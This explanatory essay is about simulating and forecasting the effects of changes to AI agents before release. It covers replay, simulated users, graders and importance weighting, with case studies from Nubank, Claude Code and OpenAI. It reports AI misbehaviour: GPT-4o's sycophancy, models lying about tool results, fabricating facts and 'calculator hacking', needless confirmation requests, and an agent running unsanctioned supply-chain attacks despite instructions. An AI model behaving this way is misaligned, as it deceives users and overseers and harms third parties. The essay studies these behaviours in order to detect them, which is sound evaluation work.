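# Simulating changes to AI agents before deployment in high-stakes settings

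## What does it mean to simulate a change to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over several steps and can act through tools. Most agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned to write replies by training on vast amounts of text. The model only produces text, but software around it turns some of that text into commands, so the agent can look up an account, correct an address, pay a refund or transfer a customer to a human employee. According to *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a report on the delivery company Meituan's customer-service agent, such agents now resolve a substantial share of customer-service conversations from start to finish.

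To simulate a change to an AI agent, developers run the altered version with stand-ins for the people, tools and records it would encounter in use, before any real person interacts with it. They then compare its behaviour with that of the current version. The current version is the *incumbent*, the altered version that might replace it is the *candidate*, and the stand-ins make up the *simulator*.

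Suppose a bank has an agent that answers messages about payment cards. It can look up a delivery, correct an address, order a replacement card and transfer the customer to staff. Staff time costs money, and the managers think the agent transfers too many customers it could have helped. So a developer adds one sentence to its instructions: "Transfer a customer only when none of your tools can resolve the request." Nothing else changes. The bank must then decide whether to release the new version.

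### What can change in an agent

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the thing being tested as the model working together with its "harness", the software that processes inputs and manages tool calls. By this definition, an agent can change a great deal while its model stays the same. An *agent change* is any alteration that can affect what the agent does. It could be a different model, new instructions, an added or redesigned tool, a new source of data, or a new setting, such as how long the model reasons before it answers.

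In practice, several of these change together. The closest real counterpart to the invented bank is Nubank, a digital bank. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes its card-delivery agent in Brazil. (Two of the co-authors work for Guardrails AI, which sells the simulator that Nubank used.) The agent's second version used the same model as the first but added a safeguard against sending duplicate cards. The third had a newer model and new rules for routing customers and keeping replies short. The fourth had a newer model again, plus tools for reading and updating the delivery address. If the fourth version does better than the third, the comparison alone cannot show whether the improvement came from the model or the tools.

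Small changes can do real damage. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut delays. Its tests had shown slightly weaker results and much faster replies, and the company misjudged which of the two users would care about.
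- A change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, instead cleared it at every later turn. The agent kept working while losing track of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Code reviews and automated tests missed the fault, which appeared only in those resumed sessions.
- A new instruction capped the length of the agent's messages. Several weeks of testing showed no harm. When Anthropic later removed instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, one of them showed a 3% drop.

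That last change is uncomfortably close to what the bank has in mind: one reasonable sentence, added for a reasonable purpose.

Sometimes a supplier changes an agent, rather than the firm that deploys it. The lowered effort setting, for example, reached subscribers on some versions of Anthropic's products who could not change the default at the time, Fortune (2026) reported. Suppliers also replace the underlying model. Google Cloud offers model names that always point to the latest stable version, so a firm that uses one can receive a different model without editing anything. Microsoft lets customers of its Azure OpenAI service stay on a specific version while they test the next one, but only until that version's retirement date. After that, customers who have switched off automatic upgrades get errors instead of answers, according to Microsoft's guide to model versions.

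### Two questions about an agent

Most published tests of AI systems are designed to measure how good an agent is. The bank instead wants to know what will change if it replaces the incumbent with the candidate.

The answers can differ. Suppose each version goes through the same 1,000 conversations and fails in 100 of them. The incumbent's failures might be mostly needless transfers, which take up staff time, while ten of the candidate's leave a stolen card working. Nobody at the bank would call the two versions equivalent, but a table of overall scores would show no difference. Anthropic makes a related distinction between tests of what an agent can do well and regression tests, which check that it still handles everything it used to handle. Regression tests cover only half of the bank's question, because the candidate may also behave in new ways that nobody has written a test for.

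Comparison also makes one thing easier. *Fidelity* is how closely a simulation matches real use in the respects that matter for the decision, and the *simulation-to-reality gap* is the difference between an agent's measured results in simulation and its results in real use. Say the incumbent really fails 8% of the time and the candidate 11%, and the simulator is full of unusually difficult customers, so that it shows 18% and 21%. Both figures are wrong by ten points, yet the difference of three points is right. In general:

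measured difference = true difference + (candidate's gap − incumbent's gap)

If the two gaps are equal, they cancel. Alcobaça and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that a simulator need not reproduce real-world figures exactly, as long as it exposes differences large enough to affect the decision. But nothing guarantees that the gaps are equal. In their own data, the simulator overstated the failures of one version of Nubank's agent and understated those of another. Errors like these would hide a difference of three points between versions, though a difference of thirty might still be visible.

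### The parts of a simulation

A simulation of a conversation needs four parts:

- The *source of situations* supplies what each run is about: past conversations, scripts, or scenarios that a person or a model has made up.
- The *simulated user*, usually a language model with a goal and a persona, plays the person talking to the agent.
- The *tool simulator* answers the agent's tool calls without touching the real system.
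- The *grader*, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, decides whether a response or a conversation counts as a failure.

Ada's *Simulations* is a commercial product for testing customer-service agents. According to its documentation, the tester writes the customer's opening message and a scenario describing what the customer wants and knows, and how they react to a refusal. The tester also describes the records that the firm's systems should return, and lists between one and ten outcomes that the agent must achieve to pass. The conversation then runs automatically for up to 40 turns. The tools that call the firm's own systems are live by default, so a bank's simulations would send real requests to its systems until someone switched those tools to simulated answers.

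Not every method has all four parts. *PRISM* (2026), a method for testing agents on the Yellow.ai platform, feeds the agent a fixed script of customer messages, so the customer cannot react to what the agent does. *Replay* gives the candidate the opening of a past conversation and has it write the next response. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the best-known version, which the company calls deployment simulation. Replay needs no simulated user, because a real person already wrote the messages, but it normally stops after one response.

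### One conversation under two versions

In the bank example, the simulated user plays a customer whose new card has not come. Both versions of the agent look up the delivery, find that the courier left the card at her registered address six days ago, and tell her so. She replies that she moved in March, and both ask for her new address. When she gives it, both update her address and offer a replacement card. After three exchanges, the two transcripts differ only in wording.

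In her fourth message she accepts the replacement and mentions that her app shows a payment of 38 euros that she doesn't recognise. The incumbent, which may hand over whenever it is unsure, transfers her to staff. The candidate uses its card-ordering tool to resolve her original request, suggests that the shop may trade under another name, and says goodbye. At this bank an old card keeps working until the customer activates the new one, so whoever picked up the envelope at her old address can keep spending for another week.

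The failure appears at the fourth turn because the old and new instructions call for the same action until then. The candidate would therefore always pass a test built only from opening messages. Replay could catch the failure if the bank had a record of a similar conversation and started the replay at the customer's fourth message. But OpenAI's method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), keeps the earlier messages fixed and regenerates only the next response, so it could not show what happens after the candidate's own reply takes the conversation somewhere new. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates, so this limitation may matter less than it seems. However, OpenAI was estimating how often broad kinds of misbehaviour occur across ordinary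 chat traffic. Whether a card gets blocked is a narrower question, and the answer depends more on how the conversation unfolds from turn to turn.

Someone also has to notice the failure when the simulated conversation runs, and the managers' own goal makes that harder. When Nubank compared versions of its later card agent in simulation, Alcobaça and colleagues had a language model judge only whether a transfer to staff was unnecessary. By that measure, the invented candidate does very well at the fourth turn because it transferred nobody. Their general procedure also calls for standing criteria alongside the one under test, and these could include a rule that unfamiliar payments go to staff. Anthropic had the same problem with web search, where testing only the cases in which an agent should search can produce an agent that searches for almost everything. The bank therefore needs to simulate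 both customers who should reach staff and customers who should not. An agent can also transfer customers too readily. One training method that Jiang and colleagues tried on Meituan's agent produced a model that handed customers over immediately and passed 15.1% of its simulated cases.

A simulation's usefulness also depends on what the grader can check. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the world at the end of it. An agent can tell a traveller that her flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. In the bank's case, the transcript reads pleasantly, but a stranger ends up with an active card. A grader can check that outcome only if the tool simulator tracks which cards are active. If the simulator reports only that the order went through, the simulation omits the most important fact about the conversation.

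Finally, a single run is weak evidence, because a language model can respond differently each time to the same input. If the candidate mishandles the unfamiliar payment 30% of the time, one run has a 70% chance of looking fine, while ten independent runs have about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of all looking fine. The bank needs to run the incumbent the same number of times, because it may sometimes fail here too and the bank wants to measure the difference between the two failure rates.

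### How simulation differs from other tests

Developers have several other ways to examine a candidate. The table compares them by what the candidate interacts with and who is affected by its mistakes.

| Method | What the candidate meets | Who bears a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | A standard set of tasks with standard scoring | Nobody outside the test |
| Adversarial testing | Inputs that testers design to provoke failures | Nobody outside the test |
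| Simulation | Replayed conversations, or simulated users and tools | Nobody outside the test, if every tool that can alter a real record is a stand-in |
| Shadow test | Live inputs, while the developer records its outputs and nobody acts on them | Nobody, since users get the incumbent's answers |
| Staged release | A small share of real users at first, then more as results come in | The early users |
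| A/B test | Real users whom the developer assigns at random to the incumbent or the candidate | The users who get the worse version |

Benchmarks and simulations overlap more than the table suggests. In InfoQ's *Simulation Can Tell You What Your Agents are Actually Doing*, Zhou Yu, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that static benchmarks with reference answers cannot adequately test conversations in which each action depends on earlier replies. Yu has an interest in this conclusion because, according to her biography for *From AI Agent Demo to Production*, she also founded Arklex.ai, which works on simulation-based testing. Her argument is sound for benchmarks that pose one question and check one answer. But τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents, includes a simulator, since a language model plays the customer. It still gives every agent the same retail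 and airline tasks, while the bank needs situations drawn from its own customers and card rules.

Adversarial testing would find the bank's fault if a tester thought of it, but it would not show how many ordinary customers would run into it. A shadow test has the great advantage of using real messages, but in conversation it has the same weakness as replay. The customer never sees what the candidate wrote, so her next message responds to the incumbent's reply.

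Only the last two methods in the table show how real people respond to the candidate, and even they can miss a fault that users like. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had a strong tendency to flatter and agree. Its review found that offline tests had generally looked good and that the small number of users in the A/B tests had seemed to like the model. The bank's customer might well give the candidate a good rating too, because it was quick and polite and she won't learn about the other card until the next payment appears.

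Firms combine these methods in sequence. At Nubank, a candidate that meets a criterion set in advance becomes eligible for a live A/B test. At Meituan, Jiang and colleagues require a candidate to at least match the deployed version on a score that combines simulation results with inspection of the simulated conversations. An online comparison follows, and then a person approves the release. A combined score might not stop the bank's candidate, because the unfamiliar payment may come up in only a handful of runs among hundreds. The new instruction could raise the score more by preventing needless transfers than those few runs lower it.

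## Why not try the change on real users first?

The bank could do without a simulator. It could give the candidate to 1% of its customers, watch the results and restore the incumbent if anything went wrong. Its evidence would come from real customers with real cards, so it would have no simulation-to-reality gap to worry about. The argument for simulating first has four steps:

1. Developers often cannot foresee what a change will do to an agent.
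2. Some of the harm that an agent can do is permanent.
3. Rare failures take many conversations to find.
4. In a live trial, customers or patients suffer the failures that the trial is looking for.

A firm should therefore look for serious failures in simulation before it exposes anyone to the candidate. This conclusion depends on all four steps of the argument. If every failure were mild, for example, a live trial would usually be the simplest way to find them.

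### Reasonable changes with unexpected effects

Microsoft's *How to test agent experience changes without shipping them* (2026) describes how often its developers guessed wrong about a coding agent. The agent's task was to upgrade projects built on the SharePoint Framework, a Microsoft toolkit. Microsoft wanted it to use a command-line tool that the documentation already recommended in a tip. The agent read the page but ignored the tip in every run. Moving the tip, rewording it and adding the exact command made no difference. The developers then tried a warning that the agent's own approach would cause build failures, and the agent switched to the tool in all five runs with the warning.

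The developers think the agent had formed a plan from its training data before it opened the page, and so treated the tip as optional. That may be right, although the runs show only what the agent did. Other changes in the same project also had surprising results:

- The developers removed links to a competing migration guide, so that more runs would find the tool. One run in five found it. The other four now had neither the tool nor the guide, and the score for correct dependencies fell from 34 out of 50 to 18.
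- When the tool returned its output as JSON, a common format for structured data, the score for correct configuration rose from 72 out of 85 to a full 85. JSONL, a close relative of JSON, used 2.6 times the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and gave worse results on every measure.
- The developers gave the agent a ready-made script. It ran the script in none of ten runs and worked through the steps one at a time instead.

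Microsoft's Dev Proxy program intercepted the agent's requests and returned an altered page from the usual address, so the trials didn't touch the live documentation. Each trial took minutes, whereas publishing a change, measuring its effect and reverting it would have taken days.

These experiments were small, and five successes in five runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 55%. Microsoft was also writing to persuade developers to test this way. But the argument depends only on the claim that competent people often guess wrong about agents, and the failure of most of a dozen or more sensible ideas is decent evidence for that.

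The effects of combined changes are even harder to predict. Anthropic found that its limit on the length of Claude Code's messages caused damage in combination with other changes to the instructions. A developer who tests each change separately can miss such problems.

### Harm that remains after a rollback

Rolling back an agent replaces the software but does not undo what the agent has already done. The bank can apologise for a needless transfer and refund 38 euros, but it has no remedy if the agent has told a customer's abusive former partner about the customer's recent payments. If a clinic's agent tells a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday, the patient may suffer harm over the weekend that no later version of the agent can repair.

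Software can also repeat a mistake many times before anyone reacts. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes after a faulty software release. And an agent can do lasting harm without any tools, as when the Tessa chatbot gave dieting advice to people who had come to it about eating disorders.

Williams and colleagues point out that testing an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to predict, such as leaks of sensitive information and damaging changes to systems.

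Nobody could responsibly test for some of these harms live. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks plant malicious code in software that others rely on. OpenAI reports that in its own alignment evaluations Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall, so the comparison depends heavily on the situations tested. Running such tests on the open internet is dangerous. In a separate cybersecurity test, AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

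### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose the bank runs *n* conversations with the candidate and finds no serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The bank can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made its clean record less than 5% likely. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this gives a simple rule:

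upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*

A hundred clean conversations therefore rule out only failure rates above 3%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the bank needs about 30,000 clean conversations, and it still has to decide whether 1 in 10,000 is low enough.

Suppose the candidate actually fails once in every 1,000 conversations. Those 30,000 conversations will contain about 30 failures. A live trial would leave about 30 customers with stolen cards that still work, while a simulator would produce only 30 transcripts for someone to read. The bank could stop the live trial at the first failure, which would come after about 1,000 conversations on average, but only if somebody recognised it as a failure at the time.

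Comparing two versions takes a different calculation. Suppose the incumbent fails in 2% of conversations and the bank wants to detect a rise to 3%. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). The number of conversations for each version is then about

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

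where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. With 2% and 3%, this gives about 3,800. The table applies the same formula to rarer failures, each time for a rise of one half.

| Rise to detect | Conversations per version | Failures in the candidate's group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | about 3,800 | about 115 |
| 0.2% to 0.3% | about 39,000 | about 117 |
| 0.02% to 0.03% | about 390,000 | about 118 |

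The number of conversations grows a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, but the number of failures barely changes. However rare the failure is, the bank needs well over a hundred failures in the candidate's group to establish a 50% increase in the failure rate, and about a third of those would not have happened under the incumbent. The bank may well accept these extra failures if they are needless transfers, but a hospital testing whether a new version misses more emergencies could not.

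A simulator also lets the bank choose which situations to test. Say an unfamiliar payment comes up in 1 of every 500 conversations about card delivery, and the candidate mishandles 30% of those. It then fails this way in 0.06% of card-delivery conversations, so the bank would need about 5,000 of them live for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. If it simulates only conversations with an unfamiliar payment, ten runs give it a 97% chance. It can then multiply the failure rate in those runs by 1/500 to estimate how often real customers would meet the problem. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar future improvement to replay, in which testers would sample more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then correct the estimate for the skew. But choosing situations helps only with those that somebody has thought of or that past records contain.

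Without such targeting, even a large number of trials will probably miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million trials, whether the trials are simulated or real. OpenAI says the lowest failure rate its replay method can detect in practice is about 1 in 200,000 messages. Rarer failures still matter for a large service. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had sent one message a week, a 1-in-10-million failure would have happened about 50 times a week.

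The 3/*n* rule bounds the failure rate only for the kind of conversation in the sample. If the bank generates 30,000 conversations from 40 scripts, it learns much more about those 40 situations than about its customers. And if the grader catches only half of all failures, the bound when it detects none doubles to 6/*n*.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI tested a change on real users, got encouraging results and released the new version, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

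The update changed a stage of training for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In this stage, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and the model becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored well. OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

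Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, for instance by making responses look better to the people who judge them without improving them. Besides flattering users, the updated GPT-4o validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI.

OpenAI checked the updated model in four ways before release. It ran offline tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. Experts talked to the model and judged how it behaved. OpenAI also ran safety tests, mainly for harm that a malicious user could do, but also on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, it gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

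The offline tests and the A/B test had good results, but some of the experts said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it and no release test measured it. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the test results, despite the experts' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

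OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as expected, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. This was a quick response by industry standards, but users had the new version for several days, and OpenAI now worried about emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour among them.

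The A/B test worked as a measure of whether people liked the model, and apparently they did. But OpenAI had trained the model partly on the same kind of approval, so the test was poorly suited to showing that the model had become too sycophantic. In its first account, OpenAI said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A longer A/B test might have shown some of these changes, but it would also have exposed users to the model for longer.

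### Would simulation have caught it?

Replay would probably have produced the sycophantic responses. The behaviour was common enough to become obvious within a few days of ordinary use, and it appeared in the text of the replies, without tools or unusual circumstances. If OpenAI had used both versions to write the next response in several thousand recent conversations, many pairs of responses would have shown the difference.

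It is less certain that anyone would have noticed the sycophancy. If OpenAI had scored the replayed responses only for the faults it already tracked, the update would have passed again, because sycophancy was not among them. Williams and colleagues' method adds an automated audit that searches the new responses for kinds of misalignment nobody has listed yet. In a retrospective test, the audit would have found "calculator hacking", GPT-5.1's habit of using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. Sycophancy may also be harder for an audit to spot, because one warm reply to an anxious user looks polite, while pretending to search is odd in any conversation.

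A grader built to detect sycophancy would have had a much better chance, but it would have had to check for specific behaviors rather than ask which response the user would prefer. These include praising work regardless of its quality, agreeing with a claim that the conversation gave no reason to believe, and encouraging a rash decision because the user seemed set on it. Paired conversations make sycophancy easier to measure. For example, a user can present the same weak business plan as her own in one conversation and as a competitor's in another. If the model's assessment is more favorable when the plan is hers, the grader has found sycophancy without having to judge the plan's quality.

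The wording of the simulated messages would matter too. AISI reported in April 2026 that how users phrase their input affects how sycophantic a model is. Replay has an advantage because it uses real people's phrasing, while a developer who writes test messages may phrase them all as neutral questions.

So simulation would probably have caught the problem with the right grader, but not with OpenAI's existing measures. The company could have built such a grader, since its own staff had raised the risk. A measured rise in unwarranted agreement would also have been harder to set aside than a remark that the model felt slightly off.

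### The case for a small staged release

There are good reasons to skip simulation and try the change on real customers. A simulator costs money to build, must be updated whenever the bank's tools or rules change, and still only imitates customers. The bank could instead release the candidate to 1% of real customers, and if it can restore the incumbent in minutes, few people will encounter a bad candidate. Delaying a better candidate also harms customers. If the candidate would cut failures from 3% to 2%, every 10,000 conversations the incumbent handles during the delay include 100 failures the bank could have avoided.

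Developers who have had bad releases take the case for trying changes on real users seriously. After the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised broader tests, as well as gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it goes further. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that its tests would not catch everything, and that real use helps it find subtle problems such as changes in tone.

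Trying the change on real users first is the right approach when harms are reversible and easy to see. The bank's managers began with needless transfers, which suit a staged release well. Each one takes a few minutes of staff time. The staff who receive the customer know at once that the agent could have helped her and can report it the same day, so a simulator would add little except speed.

When the agent makes the opposite mistake and doesn't transfer a customer it should have, no member of staff sees the conversation, and the customer may well leave satisfied. The bank would see fewer transfers and good ratings in the 1% release, and would extend it to everyone.

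Even visible failures can take time to recognise. Anthropic's reduction in Claude Code's reasoning effort stayed in place from 4 March to 7 April, and the fault that erased the agent's earlier reasoning lasted from 26 March to 10 April. Users complained from early March, but Anthropic at first found their complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague, uneven decline. These users were programmers who could inspect the agent's work as it went along. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ (2026) noted that in automated pipelines a drop in quality stays hidden until several tasks later. Many agents in banks and hospitals work this way, passing their output to another program without a person reading it.

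A small release also limits what the bank learns, because it limits harm by giving the candidate few conversations. Suppose the bank handles 10,000 conversations a day and the candidate makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000. A 1% release gives it 100 conversations a day, so there is an 82% chance that no such mistake happens in the first two days (0.999²⁰⁰). If the bank then releases the candidate to everyone, it should expect about ten serious mistakes a day. If it instead keeps the release at 1% for a month, it should expect about three, but each would harm a customer, and the bank may not recognise the mistakes.

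The more candidates a firm wants to try, the more live conversations it needs. Alcobaça and colleagues screened 29 configurations of Nubank's card agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. Giving each configuration 3,800 live conversations would have taken about 110,000 and exposed customers to the poor configurations as well as the good ones. If Nubank divided the simulated conversations evenly, each configuration got only about 550, far too few to tell a failure rate of 2% from one of 3%. Nubank leaves differences that small to live tests.

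This division of work is sensible and answers the objection about cost and exposure, but it doesn't address the point about truthfulness. More simulated conversations make an estimate more precise, but they don't correct for simulated customers who behave differently from real ones. The bank can trust its 30,000 clean simulated conversations only as far as the simulator's past predictions have matched what happened after release.

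## How well does replaying past conversations predict a new version's behaviour?

OpenAI ran the most detailed public test of such predictions. It used replay to forecast how often new versions of the model behind ChatGPT would misbehave, and later counted how often they did. In replay, the new version must write thousands of responses and a grader must judge them. A firm with good records might hope to avoid this work by estimating the new version's performance from the old conversations alone.

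### Why old logs are not enough

The bank's records show what customers asked, what the current version replied and what happened next. The new version would have handled some of those customers differently. But the current version doesn't always respond the same way, so in some of the old conversations it probably did what the new version would have done. The bank could count those conversations more heavily when predicting how the new version would perform.

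Statisticians call this *importance weighting*. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, used it to predict the effects of changes to an advertising system. Applied to an agent, the estimate is

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *y*ᵢ × *P*_new(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / *P*_old(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the conversation so far, *a*ᵢ is the incumbent's response, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the conversation then went wrong and 0 otherwise. The two probabilities are the candidate's and the incumbent's chances of giving that response. If the candidate is four times as likely as the incumbent to give it, the conversation counts four times.

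Suppose the incumbent transfers 80% of customers at a certain point and handles 20% itself, while the candidate does the reverse. In 100 old conversations, 4 of the 80 transfers went wrong, and so did 5 of the 20 conversations that the incumbent handled. Each transfer gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each conversation the incumbent handled gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. The candidate's estimated failure rate is (4 × 0.25 + 5 × 4)/100 = 21%, compared with 9% for the incumbent. The bank can calculate this without generating any new replies. But the estimate is only valid if the incumbent's choices were partly random and didn't depend on anything missing from the records. If it transferred all the difficult customers, the 20 conversations it handled provide little evidence of how well the candidate would handle the other 80.

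The method works very well under the right conditions. Bottou and colleagues randomly varied the thresholds that decided which adverts appeared prominently on the search engine Bing. They used 22 million results pages to estimate the effects of lower thresholds. When they lowered the thresholds by about 18% for a separate group of pages, the measured effects closely matched the estimates.

An agent's response is much harder to handle than a threshold. A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The weight is therefore a product too:

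weight = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*_T

where each *r* is the candidate's probability of choosing a token divided by the incumbent's, and *T* is the number of tokens. If the candidate is 5% more likely to choose each token of a 200-token reply, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it is 5% less likely each time, the weight is about 0.00004. A few replies then dominate the estimate, and the result depends on whatever happened to those few customers.

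*VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, notes that the variance of these weights grows exponentially with length. If the square of *r* averages 1.05 and the tokens vary independently, a million logged replies of 200 tokens give about as much information as 58 replies from the candidate (1,000,000/1.05²⁰⁰).

Bottou and colleagues deal with extreme weights by dropping the records that have them. But these are the replies that the candidate would often write and the incumbent almost never did, so dropping them removes much of what the bank wants to know about. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested the alternatives on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They tried to rank five versions of a system, one of them deliberately unhelpful. Weighting the old responses put 38% of pairs in the right order, which is worse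 than tossing a coin. A technique that evened out the weights raised this to 47%. When they generated new responses and scored them with a calibrated grader, they got 94% right. (A stronger model, GPT-5, supplied the reference verdicts, so the 94% measures agreement with GPT-5 and not with people.)

Importance weighting is still useful when an agent chooses among a few options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies it to a health-coaching agent's choice of tool and conversational style. Because the agent had only a few options, at most 0.29% of the weights reached the cap of 50. The bank could similarly use its logs to study how often an agent should transfer customers, but not to predict what the candidate would say to them.

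### What replay loses

Replay avoids the weights by having the candidate write its own response. But the outcome of that response is unknown, because the customer in the record reacted to what the incumbent wrote.

Bottou and colleagues say that, in general, replay works only if the analyst knows every step between the change and the thing measured. A program that labels photographs meets this condition because the correct labels are already on file. In a conversation, the analyst doesn't know how the person would reply to the new version, so a grader has to judge the new version's response directly, and the replay predicts the grader's verdicts.

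Those verdicts can be badly wrong. In 50 runs, Landesberg and Narayan calculated 95% confidence intervals directly from a cheap grader's scores, and none of the intervals contained the reference value. They propose collecting a small number of better labels, learning how the cheap scores relate to them, and checking that the relationship still holds for each new version. It held for three of the other versions they checked, but the calibrated grader substantially overrated the unhelpful one. For the bank, the worst grader is one whose errors differ between the two versions. If it scores long answers too highly and the candidate writes longer ones, the candidate will look better than it is.

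### OpenAI's five steps

Williams and colleagues write *Y* for the model already in use and *X* for the candidate. Their method has five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with *Y*, keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. *X* writes the next response, in software that imitates the live service.
3. Their automated audit looks for new kinds of misalignment.
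4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list, fix the grader's instructions for every category and count the failures. These counts are the forecast.
5. If OpenAI releases *X*, they apply the same graders to real conversations with it and compare the results.

They write *X*→*Y* for the responses that *X* gives to *Y*'s users, so 5.4→5.2 means GPT-5.4 answering people who were talking to GPT-5.2. For a category of failure *c*, they use the replayed rate *r*_c(*X*→*Y*) to forecast the real rate *r*_c(*X*). They measure the error by dividing the larger rate by the smaller, so a perfect forecast scores 1.

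The same graders produce the forecast and the later measurement, so comparing the two tests the replay but not the graders. If a grader missed half of all failures in both, the forecast could still match the later measurement exactly.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of the conversations were with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine mostly concerned deception, such as inventing facts or lying about the results of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final response in each conversation.

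The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, traffic through the API (the interface that other firms' software uses to reach the model) and any conversation with an attached file. A bank or hospital would normally build its agent on ChatGPT Enterprise or the API. OpenAI therefore tested replay under the most convenient conditions, using a very large supply of ordinary chats.

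### What the forecasts got right

OpenAI reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate of a failure was 10 per 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would have been 15 or 6.7. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Some failures are a hundred times more common than others, so any forecast that identifies the common ones will correlate strongly with the actual rates. Replay's median error for GPT-5.4 is about 1.5, calculated from the rates that Williams and colleagues publish, and assuming that GPT-5.2's rates will continue gives about the same error.

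Replay is more useful when something changes. The table shows a selection of categories, with failures per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
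| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The top row is the best evidence for the method. Lying about tools became three times as common, and replay predicted the new rate almost exactly. A firm that saw this forecast before release would have had time to address the problem.

Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover only nine categories of disallowed content. Over three releases, the real rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) and the older tests in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, replay predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes that large.

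The percentages somewhat overstate replay's advantage. Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism, where neither version failed on any prompt, so the tests made no prediction. Without those cases, replay was right in 9 out of 10 and the older tests in 7 out of 10. Replay's one miss was also serious, because it predicted that disallowed sexual content would fall by about a third with GPT-5.2, but the real rate rose by about two-thirds.

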